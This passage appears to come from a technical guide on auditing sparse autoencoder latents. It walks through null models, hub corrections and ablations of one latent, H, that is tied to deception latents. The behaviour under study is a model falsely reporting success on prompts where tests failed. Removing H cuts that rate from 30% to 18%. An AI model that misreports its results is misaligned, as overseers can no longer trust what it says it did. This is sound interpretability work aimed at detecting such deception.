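**Rewired graphs.** The auditor can also swap the endpoints of randomly chosen links, so that every latent keeps its number of links but not its neighbours. In these rewired graphs, H appears on an average of 0.6 of the deception latents' 25 lists because of its popularity alone. It actually appears on 11, which is far more than popularity would explain. Popularity would be enough to explain an appearance on just one list, since a latent with 400 links appears on at least one of 25 random lists 46% of the time. This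 null model cannot show whether 400 links is too many, because H has 400 in every rewired graph.

Latents on the same subject tend to share neighbours, so the 11 lists are not independent evidence. The auditor therefore checks 200 groups of 25 similar latents on other subjects and finds H on at most three lists in any group.

To control for frequency, the auditor compares H, which fires on 4% of tokens, with 50 latents that fire on 3% to 5%. None of the 50 is on more than 60 lists. H is active on 12% of the tokens where a deception latent fires, compared with 2% to 7% for the others. If the others had matched H on both measures, its frequency would have been enough to explain why it is on so many lists.

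An auditor who screens the whole dictionary instead of one latent also has to control false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the latents that preserve the statistical relations among them but carry no extra information about the outcome. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy does.

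The auditor then applies two hub corrections separately and checks which links remain. Centring reduces H's count to 180 and leaves H on 8 of the 11 deception lists. Mutual proximity reduces the count to 140 and leaves H on 7. H is on six of the lists under both corrections, and the auditor should report those six links. If no links remain under both corrections, the auditor should not cite any of them as evidence, though some could still be real.

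Finally, the auditor sets H to zero on 1,000 prompts where tests have failed. The controls are 20 latents similar to H in frequency, activation size and alignment with the first principal component, and random directions removed at the same strength. False reports of success fall from 30% to 18% when H is removed, but stay between 27% and 32% when any one control is removed instead. Sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points for each rate. Removing H raises the loss on unrelated text by about the same small amount as removing a control.

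An audit should measure changes in the model's behaviour rather than count how many other latents change. In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, Li found that setting a latent to zero changed which latents the next dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases, but reducing it by a tenth did so in only 19% to 25%. A count of changed latents therefore depends heavily on how strong the intervention is. Li's improved method for predicting these changes was also worse at predicting the model's output in a grammar test.

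Different results would have supported different conclusions:

| Result | Verdict on H |
|---|---|
| Random directions give about 400 links, and removing H has no specific effect | Nuisance hub |
| Random directions give about 400 links, but removing H specifically reduces false reports | Relevant to the behaviour, but its links are not evidence of this |
| Other latents with the same frequency are equally popular | Probably a hub because of frequency |
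| Links survive every check, but removing H has no specific effect | Related in content, with no evidence that it causes the behaviour |
| Removing H does unusual damage to unrelated text as well | General disruption, which needs checking in a second dictionary |
| Links survive, and removing H specifically reduces false reports | Meaningful hub for this behaviour |

H fits the last row. It is not a bottleneck, because the model still makes false reports on 18% of the prompts when H is removed. The fourth verdict would need one more check, since another latent can take over when H is absent. Removing H together with its near-duplicates would help show whether this happens.

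The test cannot find a latent that the original search missed. About 819 latents in this dictionary are on no list, and a random sample of 100 of them would include any particular one only 12% of the time. Ranking all 16,384 latents by attribution difference is a better check because the ranking doesn't depend on how many lists a latent is on.
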